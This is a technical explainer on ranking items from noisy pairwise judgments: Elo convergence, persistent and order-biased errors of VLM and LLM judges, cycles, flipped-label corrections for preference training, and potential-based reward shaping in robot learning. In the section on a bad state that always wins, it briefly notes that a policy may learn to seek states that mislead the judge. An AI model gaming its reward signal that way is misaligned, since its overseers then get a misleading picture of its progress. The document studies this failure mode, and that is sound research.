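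These calculations assume that the ratings reach an equilibrium. Cortez and Tossounian (2026) proved that they do in *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems*, for any number of players with constant true skills who meet in random pairs. The ratings have exactly one long-run distribution, and they approach it exponentially fast from any reasonable starting point.

Part of the proof considers two copies of the system that start with different ratings but receive the same results. The distance between their ratings shrinks or stays the same with each comparison, and eventually goes to zero. A bad start or an early run of wrong answers therefore has no permanent effect on the ratings.

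The long-run distribution covers every possible combination of ratings, so even the worst item will at some point have the highest rating if the process runs long enough. This may take an extremely long time if the item is far behind.

Cortez and Tossounian also proved that, for small steps, the average distance between ratings and true skills is at most a constant times the square root of the step size, K. Dividing K by four halves this limit. Their simulations of two players followed the square-root rule closely for small steps. At the largest step they tried, equivalent to about 400 chess points, the distribution of a rating had two peaks.

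Even the long-run average of a rating is slightly off. The logistic curve flattens as the better item's lead grows, so a swing above the equilibrium lead changes the expected score less than an equal swing below it. The average lead therefore has to be slightly too large for the average expected score to match the actual win rate. With a step of 32, the excess is about 3 points for an item that wins 60% of the time and about 10 points for one that wins 80%. Because this error exaggerates the better item's lead, it doesn't reverse the order in a contest between two items.

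Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti (2024), in *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*, studied what happens if one averages each rating over time instead of using its latest value. Their proof assumes Bradley-Terry answers and a cap on the ratings. Suppose there are n items and the average covers t comparisons, after an initial period that one discards. With high probability, the mean squared error per item, in Bradley-Terry units, is at most

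C × (η + (ln n)² / (λt)) / (λn).

Here η is the learning rate K/u, C grows exponentially with the range of true scores, and λ measures how well the schedule links the items. The second term in the large bracket vanishes as t grows, but the first remains unless η shrinks too, because it comes from the bias in the average. If every pair is equally likely to be compared, λn is close to 2, and the number of comparisons per item needed for a good estimate grows only as a power of ln n.

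Elo ratings take much longer to become accurate when the schedule rarely links groups of players. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti simulated two groups of 20 players in which everyone could play within their own group but only one pair could play between groups. If all 381 possible pairs are equally likely, only one comparison in 381 directly compares the groups. Choosing the linking pair far more often reduced the error much faster. In their theory, n players in two groups joined by a single link need on the order of n³ comparisons when all pairs are equally likely and n under the best schedule, up to logarithmic factors.

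### Large steps, small steps and averages

A large step lets a new item climb quickly but makes all ratings noisier. The formulas above put numbers on this.

| Step | Standard deviation of a lead | Share of time a 60% winner is ahead | Time constant for a new 80% winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 37 points | 97% | 136 comparisons |
| 16 | 53 points | 91% | 68 comparisons |
| 32 | 75 points | 83% | 34 comparisons |
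| 64 | 105 points | 75% | 17 comparisons |

Halving the step doubles the climbing time but lowers the standard deviation by only 29%. If the step is too small for the number of comparisons, items stay near their starting ratings. Szczecinski examined six years of the world football ranking, which uses a version of Elo, and found that the ratings of the vast majority of men's national teams had not converged.

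A shrinking step moves ratings quickly at first and makes them more precise later. This works well if all the items are present from the start, but a good image added after the step has fallen to 2 has a time constant of more than 500 comparisons. FIDE avoids this by setting the step for each player separately. The step is 40 until a new player has completed 30 games, then 20, and 10 once the player has reached 2400 (juniors keep the 40 for longer).

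Averaging the ratings afterwards removes most of the noise without requiring a smaller step. For two items that meet T times, the variance of the average lead is about u² / (Tp(1 − p)), which doesn't depend on the step and is the same as for a maximum-likelihood fit to the same answers. After 1,000 comparisons, a 60% winner's average lead has a standard deviation of about 11 points, compared with 75 for its latest lead. The average puts the better item ahead with 95% probability after about 69 comparisons, compared with 65 for a majority vote. Elo therefore loses little information by discarding old answers, as long as the user reads off an average. For a new item, though, the average lags behind because it includes the ratings from the item's initial climb.

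### When errors do not follow Bradley-Terry

*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) tested the Bradley-Terry model on eight sets of real results, including chess, tennis and human votes between language models, and rejected it for all eight. Elo still predicted results well. On tennis and StarCraft records, with around 40 to 50 games per player, it did better than more flexible systems that can represent cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. On the much denser records of the card game Hearthstone, a more flexible system did slightly better.

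Their explanation starts from gradient descent. If the step size shrinks suitably, Elo's average loss exceeds that of the best Bradley-Terry fit in hindsight by at most a constant times √(n/t), whatever process generates the results. A more flexible system could eventually fit the results better, but it has more parameters to estimate and does worse while data are scarce.

Elo ratings can predict results well and still put items in the wrong order. Tang and colleagues proved that if every pair is equally likely to be compared, Elo ratings with small steps and many comparisons approach values that rank items by their average share of wins, as win counting does. For a judge with 65% accuracy on every pair of the ten drawer images, this is the correct order, but the gaps are narrow. If images 10 and 9 were compared only with each other, image 10 would settle 108 points ahead. In the full set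 it leads by about 23 points, because each rating depends on all of an image's results and image 9 does about as well against the other eight. At a step of 32, image 10 is ahead of image 9 about 62% of the time. Raising that to 95% would take a step of about 1, or averaging the ratings over many comparisons.

Uneven pairing can make Elo converge to a wrong ranking. Tang and colleagues give an example with five players, numbered from best to worst. Player 2 would beat player 3 in 60% of games, but they never play each other. Player 3 plays only player 5 and wins 99% of the time, which puts it about 800 points ahead of player 5. Player 2 plays players 1 and 4. It beats player 4 only 70% of the time, and player 4 is about level with player 5, so player 2 is only about 155 points ahead of player 5. Elo therefore ranks player 3 far above player 2. In a simulation with 10,000 games, the confidence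 intervals for the two ratings were far apart, so the wrong ranking looked certain.

This could not happen if the answers followed the Bradley-Terry model, because the results against players 4 and 5 would imply the right result between players 2 and 3. The risk matters for any system that uses the ratings to choose the next pair. Tang and colleagues found that in seven of their eight datasets, stronger players tended to meet stronger opponents.

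## Errors that repetition does not remove

A VLM that always returns its most likely answer gives the same label each time it sees the same two images in the same order, so its errors are persistent. Addanki, Galhotra and Saha (2021), in *How to Design Robust Algorithms using Noisy Comparison Oracle*, note that repeating a question often leaves an error unchanged and sometimes makes errors more frequent. For the ten drawer images, 140 rounds would still take 6,300 questions but would give only 45 distinct answers, one for each pair.

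### What one answer per pair can recover

*Noisy sorting without resampling* (Braverman and Mossel, 2007) studies a judge that gives one fixed answer for each pair of n items. Each answer is right with probability at least ½ + γ, where γ > 0, and errors on different pairs are independent. Braverman and Mossel look for the order that contradicts the fewest answers, which is also the most likely true order if accuracy is the same on every pair.

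They proved that any such order is very probably close to the true one. The average distance of an item from its true place stays below a constant, however long the list is, and the largest distance grows only with log n. This is because moving one item d places from its true place changes its position relative to d others, and the new order fits the answers at least as well as the true one only if at least half of those d answers are wrong. For a judge with 75% accuracy, the chance of that is 25% for one place, 8% for ten and about 0.01% for fifty.

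The ranking is not exact because neighbouring items can end up in the wrong order. Suppose accuracy is 65% on every pair. Swapping images 9 and 10 in the true order affects only the answer to their direct comparison, because all the other images rank below both. The other 44 answers therefore carry no information about which of the two is better, and any method gets this pair wrong at least 35% of the time.

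For two items d places apart and a judge with accuracy p, Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults*, proved that every method puts them in the wrong order with probability at least

½ × ((1 − p) / p)^(2d − 1).

It follows that no method can do better than the log n limit on the largest displacement with high probability.

A similar argument limits how often a method can find the best image. Moving the best image down d places changes the probability of d answers, each by a factor of at most p / (1 − p). Because a method sees only the answers, its chance of choosing the image in place d + 1 is at least ((1 − p) / p)^d times its chance of choosing the best one. These chances add up to 1, which sets a maximum for the chance of choosing the best image. For ten images and the same accuracy on every pair, the maximums are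 as follows.

| Accuracy | Best image on top, at most | Top image within 4 cm of the best, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 46% | 85% |
| 80% | 75% | 98% |
| 90% | 89% | 99.9% |

Enough repetition would bring every figure in the table close to 100% if the errors were independent. When errors persist across repetitions, each figure has a ceiling that only a more accurate judge or some other source of information can raise.

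For a long list of n items, the guarantees concern the rank of the chosen item. Addanki and colleagues give a simple method for finding an item whose rank is at most on the order of (log n)², with a failure probability that shrinks as a power of n. They cite a more complicated method that lowers this bound to the order of log n.

### Many rivals instead of many repetitions

A persistent error is specific to one pair of images and recurs each time that pair is compared. If errors on different pairs are independent, comparing image 6 with 100 different images gives 100 independent draws of the error, while comparing it with image 7 100 times gives the same draw each time.

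Suppose a judge with 65% accuracy on every pair compares two images from a large pool, and 30% of the other images lie between them in quality. The direct comparison is right 65% of the time, and repeating it doesn't help. If the judge compares each of the two with the same 100 other images, the better one wins nine more comparisons than the worse one on average. This difference has a standard deviation of 6.7, so the better image comes out ahead about 91% of the time. With 400 other images, this rises to 99.6%.

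Ranking images by their wins against the whole pool still leaves a fairly large error in each image's rank. At 65% accuracy, the standard deviation of this error is about 16 places in a pool of 100 and 160 places in a pool of 10,000. Part of the error is noise from comparisons with images far away in the ranking.

*Sorting with Recurrent Comparison Errors* (Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that compares each item with a progressively smaller set of neighbours. It first counts each item's wins against the whole list and sorts by that count. It then counts only wins against nearby items in the new order, sorts again, halves the size of the neighbourhood and repeats until only the closest neighbours are left.

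They simulated this method 100 times for each list length and error rate. With 75% accuracy, items ended up an average of 4.9 places from their true position in lists of 1,024 and 5.1 places in lists of 16,384. The largest displacement grew only from 54 to 71 places. But with 67% accuracy, the average displacement rose from 14 to 20 places as the lists grew, so the method needs a reasonably accurate judge.

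Persistent errors reduce the precision of the result, but the number of comparisons can stay on the same order as in sorting without errors. The 2025 method by Geissmann and colleagues needs on the order of n log n comparisons if accuracy is above 75%.

### Order bias

Suppose that in a share b of its answers the judge names the second image whatever it contains, and that its other answers are right. If we choose the order of the two images at random, the better image is second half the time, so half the biased answers are right by luck. Accuracy is then

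(1 − b) + b/2 = 1 − b/2

and it is the same for every pair. Random order has turned the bias into symmetric noise, which the methods for independent errors can handle. With b = 0.4, accuracy is 80%.

Showing the images in a fixed order leaves the bias in place. Suppose a program always shows the new image second. With b = 0.4, a new image that is better always wins, and one that is worse wins 40% of the time. If half the new images are better, average accuracy is again 80%, but all the errors now favour new images. With b above one half, even the worst new image wins most of its comparisons, so repeating the comparison and taking the majority result makes it more likely to win.

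The formula overestimates the accuracy of real judges because it assumes their other answers are always right. Ovis2 named the second image in 94% of its stated preferences, which corresponds to b = 0.89 and a predicted accuracy of 56%, but its measured accuracy was 47.7%.

Random order also can't produce a preference where the judge has none. If the judge always picks whichever image comes second in a particular pair, random order gives each image an equal chance of winning, and repeating the comparison won't reveal a preference.

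Asking about each pair in both orders doubles the number of questions. In the simple model, the judge is always right when the better image is second, and right with probability 1 − b when the better image is first. If we label only the pairs on which the two answers agree, every label is right, but a share b of the pairs gets no label.

If we count all the answers instead, asking in both orders gives the same expected margin of right over wrong answers as asking two questions in random order, with less noise. The advantage grows with the bias. At b = 0.4, the two questions are worth about 2.7 questions in random order, and at b = 0.8 they are worth six. (This assumes that each answer is an independent draw.)

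When a judge picks a different image in each order, its probabilities can still show a preference. If it gives image A a 95% chance in one order and 45% in the other, the average is 70%, but counting only its answers would give a tie. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared averaging probabilities with counting answers, using judges of written text. When Llama-3.1-8B explained its reasoning before choosing between two responses, averaging its probabilities over both orders raised accuracy on one benchmark from 68.9% to 74.2%, with ties counted as half right. For the stronger GPT-4o, the gain was only 0.2 points.

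### Cycles

If the judge's answers form a cycle (A over B, B over C and C over A), every ranking contradicts at least one of those answers.

Independent errors are enough to produce a cycle, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the judge is right with probability p on each of the three pairs, the chance of a cycle is p(1 − p). That is 25% for a judge that guesses and 9% for one that is right 90% of the time. Cycles can also arise when a judge uses different criteria for different pairs, such as how far a drawer is open in one pair and how firm the robot's grip is in another.

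The most detailed evidence comes from text comparisons. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two older OpenAI models judge 20 language models' answers to the 805 instructions in the AlpacaEval benchmark. Each judge compared every pair of answers in both orders, twice per order, and the researchers averaged its stated probabilities. They counted an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie.

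For four sets of three language models, they measured how often the judge's preferences on an instruction were inconsistent.

| The three language models | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, without ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart in quality | 4.0% | 0.3% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Second and third close | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.3% |
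| First and second close | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| All close | 8.5% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

The figures with ties overstate the problem because they include cases where A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. This is expected if two small differences add up to a noticeable one. Without ties, only true cycles count, and they occur on less than 3% of instructions.

Order bias accounts for many of the inconsistencies. In the set where all three models were close, GPT-4-Turbo gave the same preferences in both orders for all three pairs on 217 instructions, and only one of these showed an inconsistency. The other 588 instructions had 67 inconsistencies. GPT-3.5-Turbo changed at least one preference when the order changed on more than 96% of instructions.

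Asking in both orders reduced GPT-4-Turbo's inconsistencies by 17% to 44% compared with random order. It slightly increased GPT-3.5-Turbo's inconsistencies, because averaging two opposite answers produced many ties. Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason before answering made its preferences less dependent on order, but more than doubled its inconsistencies, from 68 to 153.

A low rate of cycles does not show that a judge is accurate, because a judge that always picks the longer answer never produces a cycle. Xu and colleagues averaged out GPT-3.5-Turbo's order bias, but they suspect that other fixed biases, such as favoring longer answers, still determined many of its preferences.

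Xu and colleagues also tested how inconsistencies affect rankings. AlpacaEval ranks language models by their win rate against a single baseline model. When they used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the models had the same place in all 20 rankings. On average, 61% of models kept their place between any two rankings.

A round-robin comparison, in which every model meets every other, removes the need to choose a baseline. Xu and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the results, so each score depended on 19 opponents and one unusual pair had little influence. The round-robin raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on human votes, from 81.4% to 85.4%. When the scores were corrected for the judge's preference for long answers, the round-robin raised the correlation from 95.0% to 96.4%. Correcting this one systematic bias therefore raised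 the correlation more than the round-robin did.

The disadvantage is that a new model has to be compared with all the others instead of one baseline. The researchers got nearly the same result by comparing each new model with only about log₂ m of the m models already ranked, mostly those with similar scores.

*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure for a newer judge, Qwen2.5-Max, whose preferences put 68% of written answers in inconsistent groups. The two studies measure different things. *ELSPR* counts every answer in such a group, and a single cycle can connect many answers. It also treats a disagreement between the two orders as a tie, and ties can link answers into these groups. Neither study tested judges on images, so the rate of cycles among VLM judges in robotics could be quite different.

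Cycles do little harm if the judge errs only on near ties. A judge that is always right about images whose drawer positions differ by at least 4 cm ranks image 8, 9 or 10 first, even if its errors on neighbouring images are persistent, systematic or chosen to do the most damage.

If the judge errs only on images at most t apart, the image with the most wins is within 2t of the best. It must have beaten either the best image or an image that beat the best one, because otherwise the best image would have more wins. A worse image can beat a better one only if they are at most t apart, so two such wins account for a difference of at most 2t. Comparing every pair of n images once takes about n²/2 comparisons. *Sorting and Selection with Imprecise Comparisons* (2015) gives methods that need fewer, on the order of n^1.5 to find an image within 2t of the best and n^1.2 to find one within 3t.

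### A bad state that always wins

The guarantee for near ties fails if the VLM judge makes the same error about one image in all its comparisons, including those with very different images. Suppose the robot's arm covers the front of the drawer in image 1, so the judge mistakes the shut drawer for a fully open one. Image 1 then beats each of the other nine images in 90% of comparisons. On the 36 pairs that do not include image 1, the judge is right 90% of the time, and all its answers are independent.

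Image 1 is expected to win 8.1 of its nine comparisons per round, and image 10 is expected to win 7.3. After one round, image 1 has a 62% chance of being ahead of image 10, a 23% chance of being level and a 15% chance of being behind. Its chance of being ahead rises to about 96% after ten rounds and over 99.9% after 30. More comparisons make the wrong image more likely to win because they reduce the random noise but don't correct the error in the expected lead.

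This barely shows in the judge's average accuracy. In a pool of n images, only 2/n of the pairs include the bad image, so errors on that image affect the average less as the pool grows.

| Images in the pool | Average accuracy of single answers | Accuracy of majority votes with unlimited repetition | Image with the most wins in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 80% | The hidden, shut drawer |
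| 30 | 85% | 93% | The hidden, shut drawer |
| 100 | 88% | 98% | The hidden, shut drawer |
| 1,000 | 90% | 99.8% | The hidden, shut drawer |

Repeating each comparison and taking the majority answer makes the labels more accurate overall, but it also makes the majority wrong on every pair that includes the bad image, which shows the shut drawer. Those errors are enough to rank that image first.

Comparing image 1 with many rivals does not help here either. It corrects persistent errors that are independent from pair to pair, but the errors about image 1 all have the same cause and point in the same direction. A larger pool can make this problem worse. If each image has a 1% chance of misleading the judge in this way, the chance of at least one such image is about 10% in a pool of ten and 63% in a pool of 100. The chance is higher if the policy learns to seek out such states.

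The usual consistency checks would not reveal the problem. The judge prefers image 1 whichever image is shown first, and when the comparison is repeated. Its majority votes contain no cycle, since they rank image 1 first and the other nine in their true order. Bradley-Terry scores and Elo ratings would also put image 1 first.

The judge's preferences do not reliably follow the true order. *Competitive analysis of the top-K ranking problem* (Chen, Gopi and colleagues, 2016) defines a condition called strong stochastic transitivity, which requires a better item to beat every rival at least as often as a worse item does. Under this condition, a better item cannot have a lower expected share of wins. The condition fails here because image 2 is better than image 1 but beats image 5 in only 10% of comparisons, while image 1 beats image 5 in 90%. Checking the condition requires knowing the true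 order, so the judge's answers alone are not enough to detect the failure.

One remedy is to keep several candidates instead of one. Dang and Huang (2024), in *Robust Max Selection*, consider a pool in which up to k items are corrupted, so comparisons with them can have any result. Comparisons between the other items are always right. The best uncorrupted item can lose only to corrupted ones, so it has at most k losses. Dang and Huang proved that the 2k + 1 items with the fewest losses always include it, and that no smaller set is certain to do so.

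If one of the ten images is bad, keeping three is therefore enough. Something other than the judge's comparisons, such as a person or a sensor on the drawer, then has to choose among the three. A second camera could also help, unless the arm blocks its view too. The guarantee assumes an upper limit on the number of bad images and no random errors on the other pairs.

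## Experiments that flip labels at a known rate

A researcher who knows the true order can flip a chosen share of the correct labels at random and measure how much worse the ranking or the trained agent becomes. These experiments separate random errors from the systematic errors that can rank a shut drawer first. They also show how accurate the labels must be for a method to work, which is hard to learn from a real VLM because researchers can't set its error rate.

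### Why random flips keep the order

Suppose a judge prefers item A to item B with probability P, and a random process then reverses each answer with probability e. The label favours A if the judge chose A and the answer stands, or if the judge chose B and the answer flips:

P′ = (1 − e)P + e(1 − P).

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

P′ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(P − ½).

Flips therefore multiply every margin over 50% by the same factor, 1 − 2e. As long as e is below one half, this factor is positive, so the margins shrink but no preference changes direction. Above one half, the factor is negative and every preference reverses. For the ten drawer images and the Bradley-Terry judge that is right on neighbours 61% of the time, the better image wins this often:

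| Distance between the images | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped | 60% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm (neighbours) | 61% | 57% | 52% | 48% |
| 4 cm | 71% | 63% | 54% | 46% |
| 10 cm | 90% | 74% | 58% | 42% |
| 18 cm (shut and fully open) | 98% | 79% | 60% | 40% |

An image's expected share of wins is an average of these probabilities, so it shrinks towards one half by the same factor. With enough comparisons, counting wins still gives the right order if it did so before the flips. If a systematic error had already put the wrong image first, that image would stay first after random flips.

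When labels are flipped, more comparisons are needed to rank a pair. The number needed is proportional to the inverse square of the margin, so a flip rate of e multiplies it by 1/(1 − 2e)². That is a factor of 2.8 at a flip rate of 20% and 25 at 40%.

Flips also shrink large score gaps proportionally more than small ones. In Bradley-Terry units, the score difference between the shut and the fully open drawer is 4.0. If we compute it from the labels with 20% flipped, it falls to 1.3, a third of its true size, while the difference between neighbours falls only to about 60%. This does no harm if we only want the top image. It matters more when a policy maximises the scores, because the policy may have to choose between a small gain now and a large one later.

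### Undoing a known flip rate

If the flip rate is known, a change to the loss can remove this distortion. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, worked it out for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. The same correction applies to reward models. Let ℓ be the usual loss for the label as recorded and ℓ′ the loss for the opposite label. Then

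corrected loss = [(1 − e)ℓ − eℓ′] / (1 − 2e).

To see why this works, let L be the loss for the true label and L′ the loss for its opposite. With probability 1 − e the recorded label is the true one, and with probability e it is the opposite. The average corrected loss is

[(1 − e)((1 − e)L − eL′) + e((1 − e)L′ − eL)] / (1 − 2e).

The terms in L′ cancel, leaving L multiplied by ((1 − e)² − e²) / (1 − 2e), which equals 1. So, on average, training on noisy labels with the corrected loss is the same as training on clean labels with the ordinary loss.

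The individual values can be far from this average. The two possible values of the corrected loss differ by (L′ − L) / (1 − 2e), and for the Bradley-Terry loss, L′ − L is simply the score difference s in favour of the truly better item. The variance is therefore

e(1 − e)s² / (1 − 2e)².

Take images 8 and 3 again, with a score difference of 1 and a true loss of 0.31.

| Flip rate | Corrected loss if the label is right | Corrected loss if it is wrong | Variance |
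|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.19 | 1.44 | 0.14 |
| 20% | −0.02 | 1.65 | 0.44 |
| 40% | −1.69 | 3.31 | 6 |
| 45% | −4.19 | 5.81 | 25 |
| 49% | −24.2 | 25.8 | 625 |

Every row averages to 0.31, but when the flip rate e is near one half, this average is the small difference between two large numbers. At exactly one half, the labels contain no information and the formula divides by zero. The correction restores the sizes of the gaps but does not recover the information lost to the flips. Chowdhury and colleagues proved a limit on the trained policy's error that grows with 1/(1 − 2e) and shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. Keeping that limit constant takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels, the same factor as for majority votes.

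The corrected loss also falls without limit as the gap in favour of the recorded winner grows, so a flexible network that sees each pair only once can keep lowering it by exaggerating the scores. An older variant, the conservative loss, avoids this by omitting the division and adding eℓ′ instead of subtracting it. However, it shrinks the gaps, because its best fit matches the true probabilities as if they had gone through the flips twice.

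Both losses treat all labels alike, although some are more likely to be wrong than others. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) give each label its own weight. The weight falls when the fitted model strongly contradicts the label, and it can fall low enough to reverse the label. They trained a language model on data with 10% to 30% of the labels flipped, and its win rate did not fall as the flip rate rose.

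They also proved a limit on how well any method can spot a flipped label. Even if the true scores are known and flipped and unflipped labels are equally common, the best guess from a single label is wrong with probability 1/(1 + exp(|s|)). This probability is 39% for neighbouring drawer images and 2% for the shut and fully open drawers. Flipped labels are therefore easiest to spot on pairs with a large score gap, where they would do the most damage.

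A single flip rate may describe a real judge poorly. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) uses a separate flip probability for each pair, gives a pair no weight when that probability is 50%, and reverses the direction of training when it is higher. Preserving the ranking also depends on a common flip rate, because flips that affect one image's comparisons much more often than another's can change which of the two wins more.

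### Why shaping leaves the best policy unchanged

The most direct test of flipped labels in robot training comes from Müller and Kudenko. The technique behind their learned hints is called potential-based reward shaping. It uses a potential Φ, a function that gives every state a number, ideally higher for states closer to the goal. For a step from state s to state s′, the agent receives the extra reward

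F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over T steps, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, so only the two ends remain. The starting state does not depend on the policy. In a task without an end, the other term goes to zero, because γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. Shaping therefore changes the total reward of every policy by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), and the best policy stays the best whatever Φ is. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced this result in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, and *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a similarly short proof. Conversely, according to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), no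 other form of extra per-step reward keeps the best policies in every environment, apart from rescaling the original reward.

Suppose a robot opens the drawer and shuts it again, moving from a potential of 0.2 to 0.5 and back, with γ = 0.99. It gains 0.295 on the first step and loses 0.302 on the second. The discounted sum is −0.004, so the robot gains nothing by repeating the movement. A plain bonus for every opening would have rewarded the robot for opening and shutting the drawer forever.

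Because real training episodes end, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) depends on what the policy did. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that maximising the shaped reward is then no longer the same as maximising the original one. The usual remedy, which Müller and Kudenko explain in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero. The experiments here use the same remedy. Even without it, the term would be small. The potential never exceeds 0.9, so after 500 steps with γ = 0.99 the term is at most 0.006, which is less than the reward for one extra step with the drawer open.

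### Seven tasks with a small judge

The method, VLM-PBRS, draws random pairs from the images the robot has collected and gets 20 labels from the VLM every 4,000 steps, or about 5,000 labels in a training run of a million steps. A network learns Bradley-Terry scores from the labels. A sigmoid maps the scores to the range from 0 to 1, and multiplying by 0.9 gives the potential. This keeps the potential below the reward of 1 for reaching the goal, so the robot always gains by reaching it. After each network update, the program recomputes the shaping rewards for all stored experience.

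Müller and Kudenko tested the VLM Ovis2 on four tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot tasks, and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on three tasks from Franka Kitchen, a more cluttered simulated kitchen. For each task they measured the VLM's accuracy on 10,000 questions, as in the drawer-opening count described earlier. The last column of the table uses the order-bias formula to estimate what the accuracy would be if the VLM's only fault were its preference for one position.

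| Task | Judge | Measured accuracy | Share of stated preferences for the second image | Accuracy if order bias were the only fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button-press | Ovis2 | 59.4% | 81% | 69% |
| Window-open | Ovis2 | 54.7% | 94% | 56% |
| Door-open | Ovis2 | 48.5% | 89% | 61% |
| Drawer-open | Ovis2 | 47.7% | 94% | 56% |
| Microwave | Qwen3-VL | 75.3% | 42% | 92% |
| Top-burner | Qwen3-VL | 70.2% | 43% | 93% |
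| Light-switch | Qwen3-VL | 60.4% | 60% | 90% |

For button-press, order bias alone would leave the accuracy at 69%, about ten points above the measured 59.4%. In the simple model behind the formula, the judge names the second image regardless of content in 62% of its answers, and half of those are right by chance. To reach 59.4%, the judge must be right in about three quarters of the remaining 38%. So it recognises progress on this task, but it also makes other kinds of error. In the kitchen, order bias is weak and explains little of the error. On door-open and drawer-open, Ovis2 did no better than a judge that always gives the same answer.

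Shaping nevertheless sped up learning on all seven tasks compared with the sparse reward alone (one point per step at the goal). Müller and Kudenko ran each setting five times. On button-press, the robot learned faster with shaping than with a detailed reward written by humans. The gain was slight on door-open and drawer-open, where the labels were no better than chance. Adding the learned scores directly to the same sparse reward, a method based on RL-VLM-F, interfered with learning on three of the five tasks in the main comparison.

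Five labels per batch gave the worst results, while 10, 20 and 40 performed about equally well. Mean absolute error, a loss function that other researchers recommend for noisy labels, did not improve on cross-entropy.

These results do not show how much accuracy is enough. The labels were most accurate on the microwave task, yet learning was slower and less reliable there than on button-press, because the kitchen tasks are harder to explore. The accuracies were also measured on expert runs that reach the goal, while in training the judge mostly labels the behavior of an unskilled robot.

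### An oracle with a fixed accuracy

To separate accuracy from task difficulty, Müller and Kudenko replaced the VLM with an oracle on a single task, door-open. The oracle computed the correct label from positions in the simulator, then flipped it with a fixed probability. They repeated training 20 times at each accuracy level.

More accurate labels generally led to faster learning, and clear gains over the sparse reward began at 60% accuracy. This is plausible in theory because a 40% flip rate shrinks each margin to a fifth of its size but doesn't reverse it, and several thousand labels spread over similar images are enough for a network to average out much of the noise.

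The robot also learned the task when every label was wrong. In that case, the learned potential is highest for a shut door and lowest for an open one. Suppose it is 0.9 for the shut door and 0 for the open one. The robot loses 0.9 in shaping reward when it opens the door. If it stays in front of the shut door, it loses 0.009 per step, since γΦ − Φ is −0.009, and over an endless run these losses, once discounted, also add up to 0.9. The shaping therefore favors neither choice in the long run, while the robot receives one point per step when the door is open.

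Many learning algorithms keep an estimate, called a Q-value, of the future reward from taking each action in each state. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that shaping with a potential leads to the same updates as starting from Q-values that already contain the potential. Wrong labels thus act like a bad first guess that the algorithm corrects with experience. The equivalence is less exact for Müller and Kudenko's robot, because its neural networks share information between states and its potential keeps changing.

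Both explanations require a true reward. In the experiment, the simulator rewarded the robot whenever the door was actually open, regardless of the labels. Without that reward, nothing would correct the first guess. If the learned scores were the reward and every label were wrong, the best policy would be to keep the door shut. The robot also has to get the door open at least occasionally while exploring, or it will never receive the true reward.

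Müller and Kudenko are inconsistent about whether bad labels are better than none. They write that runs with less than 50% accuracy tend to do worse than the sparse baseline in the early stages, but also that all runs with shaping outperform it, even with incorrect labels, perhaps because the robot explores more. They then say the gains start at 60% accuracy. The first two statements are compatible if the runs with bad labels start slowly and overtake the baseline later, but a 60% threshold fits poorly with the claim that every run with shaping improves on the baseline. They show the comparison as learning curves and give no numbers in the text for the gaps between them. The experiment is stronger evidence that bad labels do not prevent learning than that they help.

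### Score differences as the whole reward

In *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024) ran an earlier experiment with flipped labels, using score differences without a true reward. They had language models compare written descriptions of consecutive states, trained a score network on the answers, and rewarded the agent with the new state's score minus the old one's. They reasoned that an unsure model will contradict itself when asked repeatedly. Contradictory labels pull the two scores together, so the reward for that step goes to zero instead of misleading the agent.

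The difference from potential-based shaping looks minor, since the only change in the formula is a missing γ. But it removes the guarantee. With discounting, the rewards over an endless run add up to

(1 − γ)[σ(s₁) + γσ(s₂) + γ²σ(s₃) + …] − σ(s₀),

where σ(s) is the score of state s. Apart from a constant and a scaling factor, this is the total the agent would get if each score were the reward. The best policy therefore depends on the scores, and wrong scores can change it. Müller and Kudenko make the same criticism, that the method can learn policies that are not optimal.

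Lin and colleagues measured accuracy in three versions of a simple maze, with zero, one or two locked doors. Each cell of the table gives the accuracy of the language model's own labels, followed by the accuracy of the score network trained on them.

| Language model | No lock | One lock | Two locks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 69% → 77% | 54% → 55% | 58% → 66% |
| Mixtral | 76% → 89% | 65% → 74% | 60% → 66% |
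| Llama-3 70B | 93% → 98% | 89% → 97% | 90% → 96% |
| GPT-4 | 100% → 100% | 98% → 98% | 99% → 99% |

The network was never less accurate than its labels and was often much more accurate. It has to give each state a single score, so right answers about similar pairs can offset wrong ones. Win counting works because errors cancel across opponents in the same way, but the network does this without an explicit ranking. These language models are old by now, so the relation between the two figures in the table is more useful than the figures themselves.

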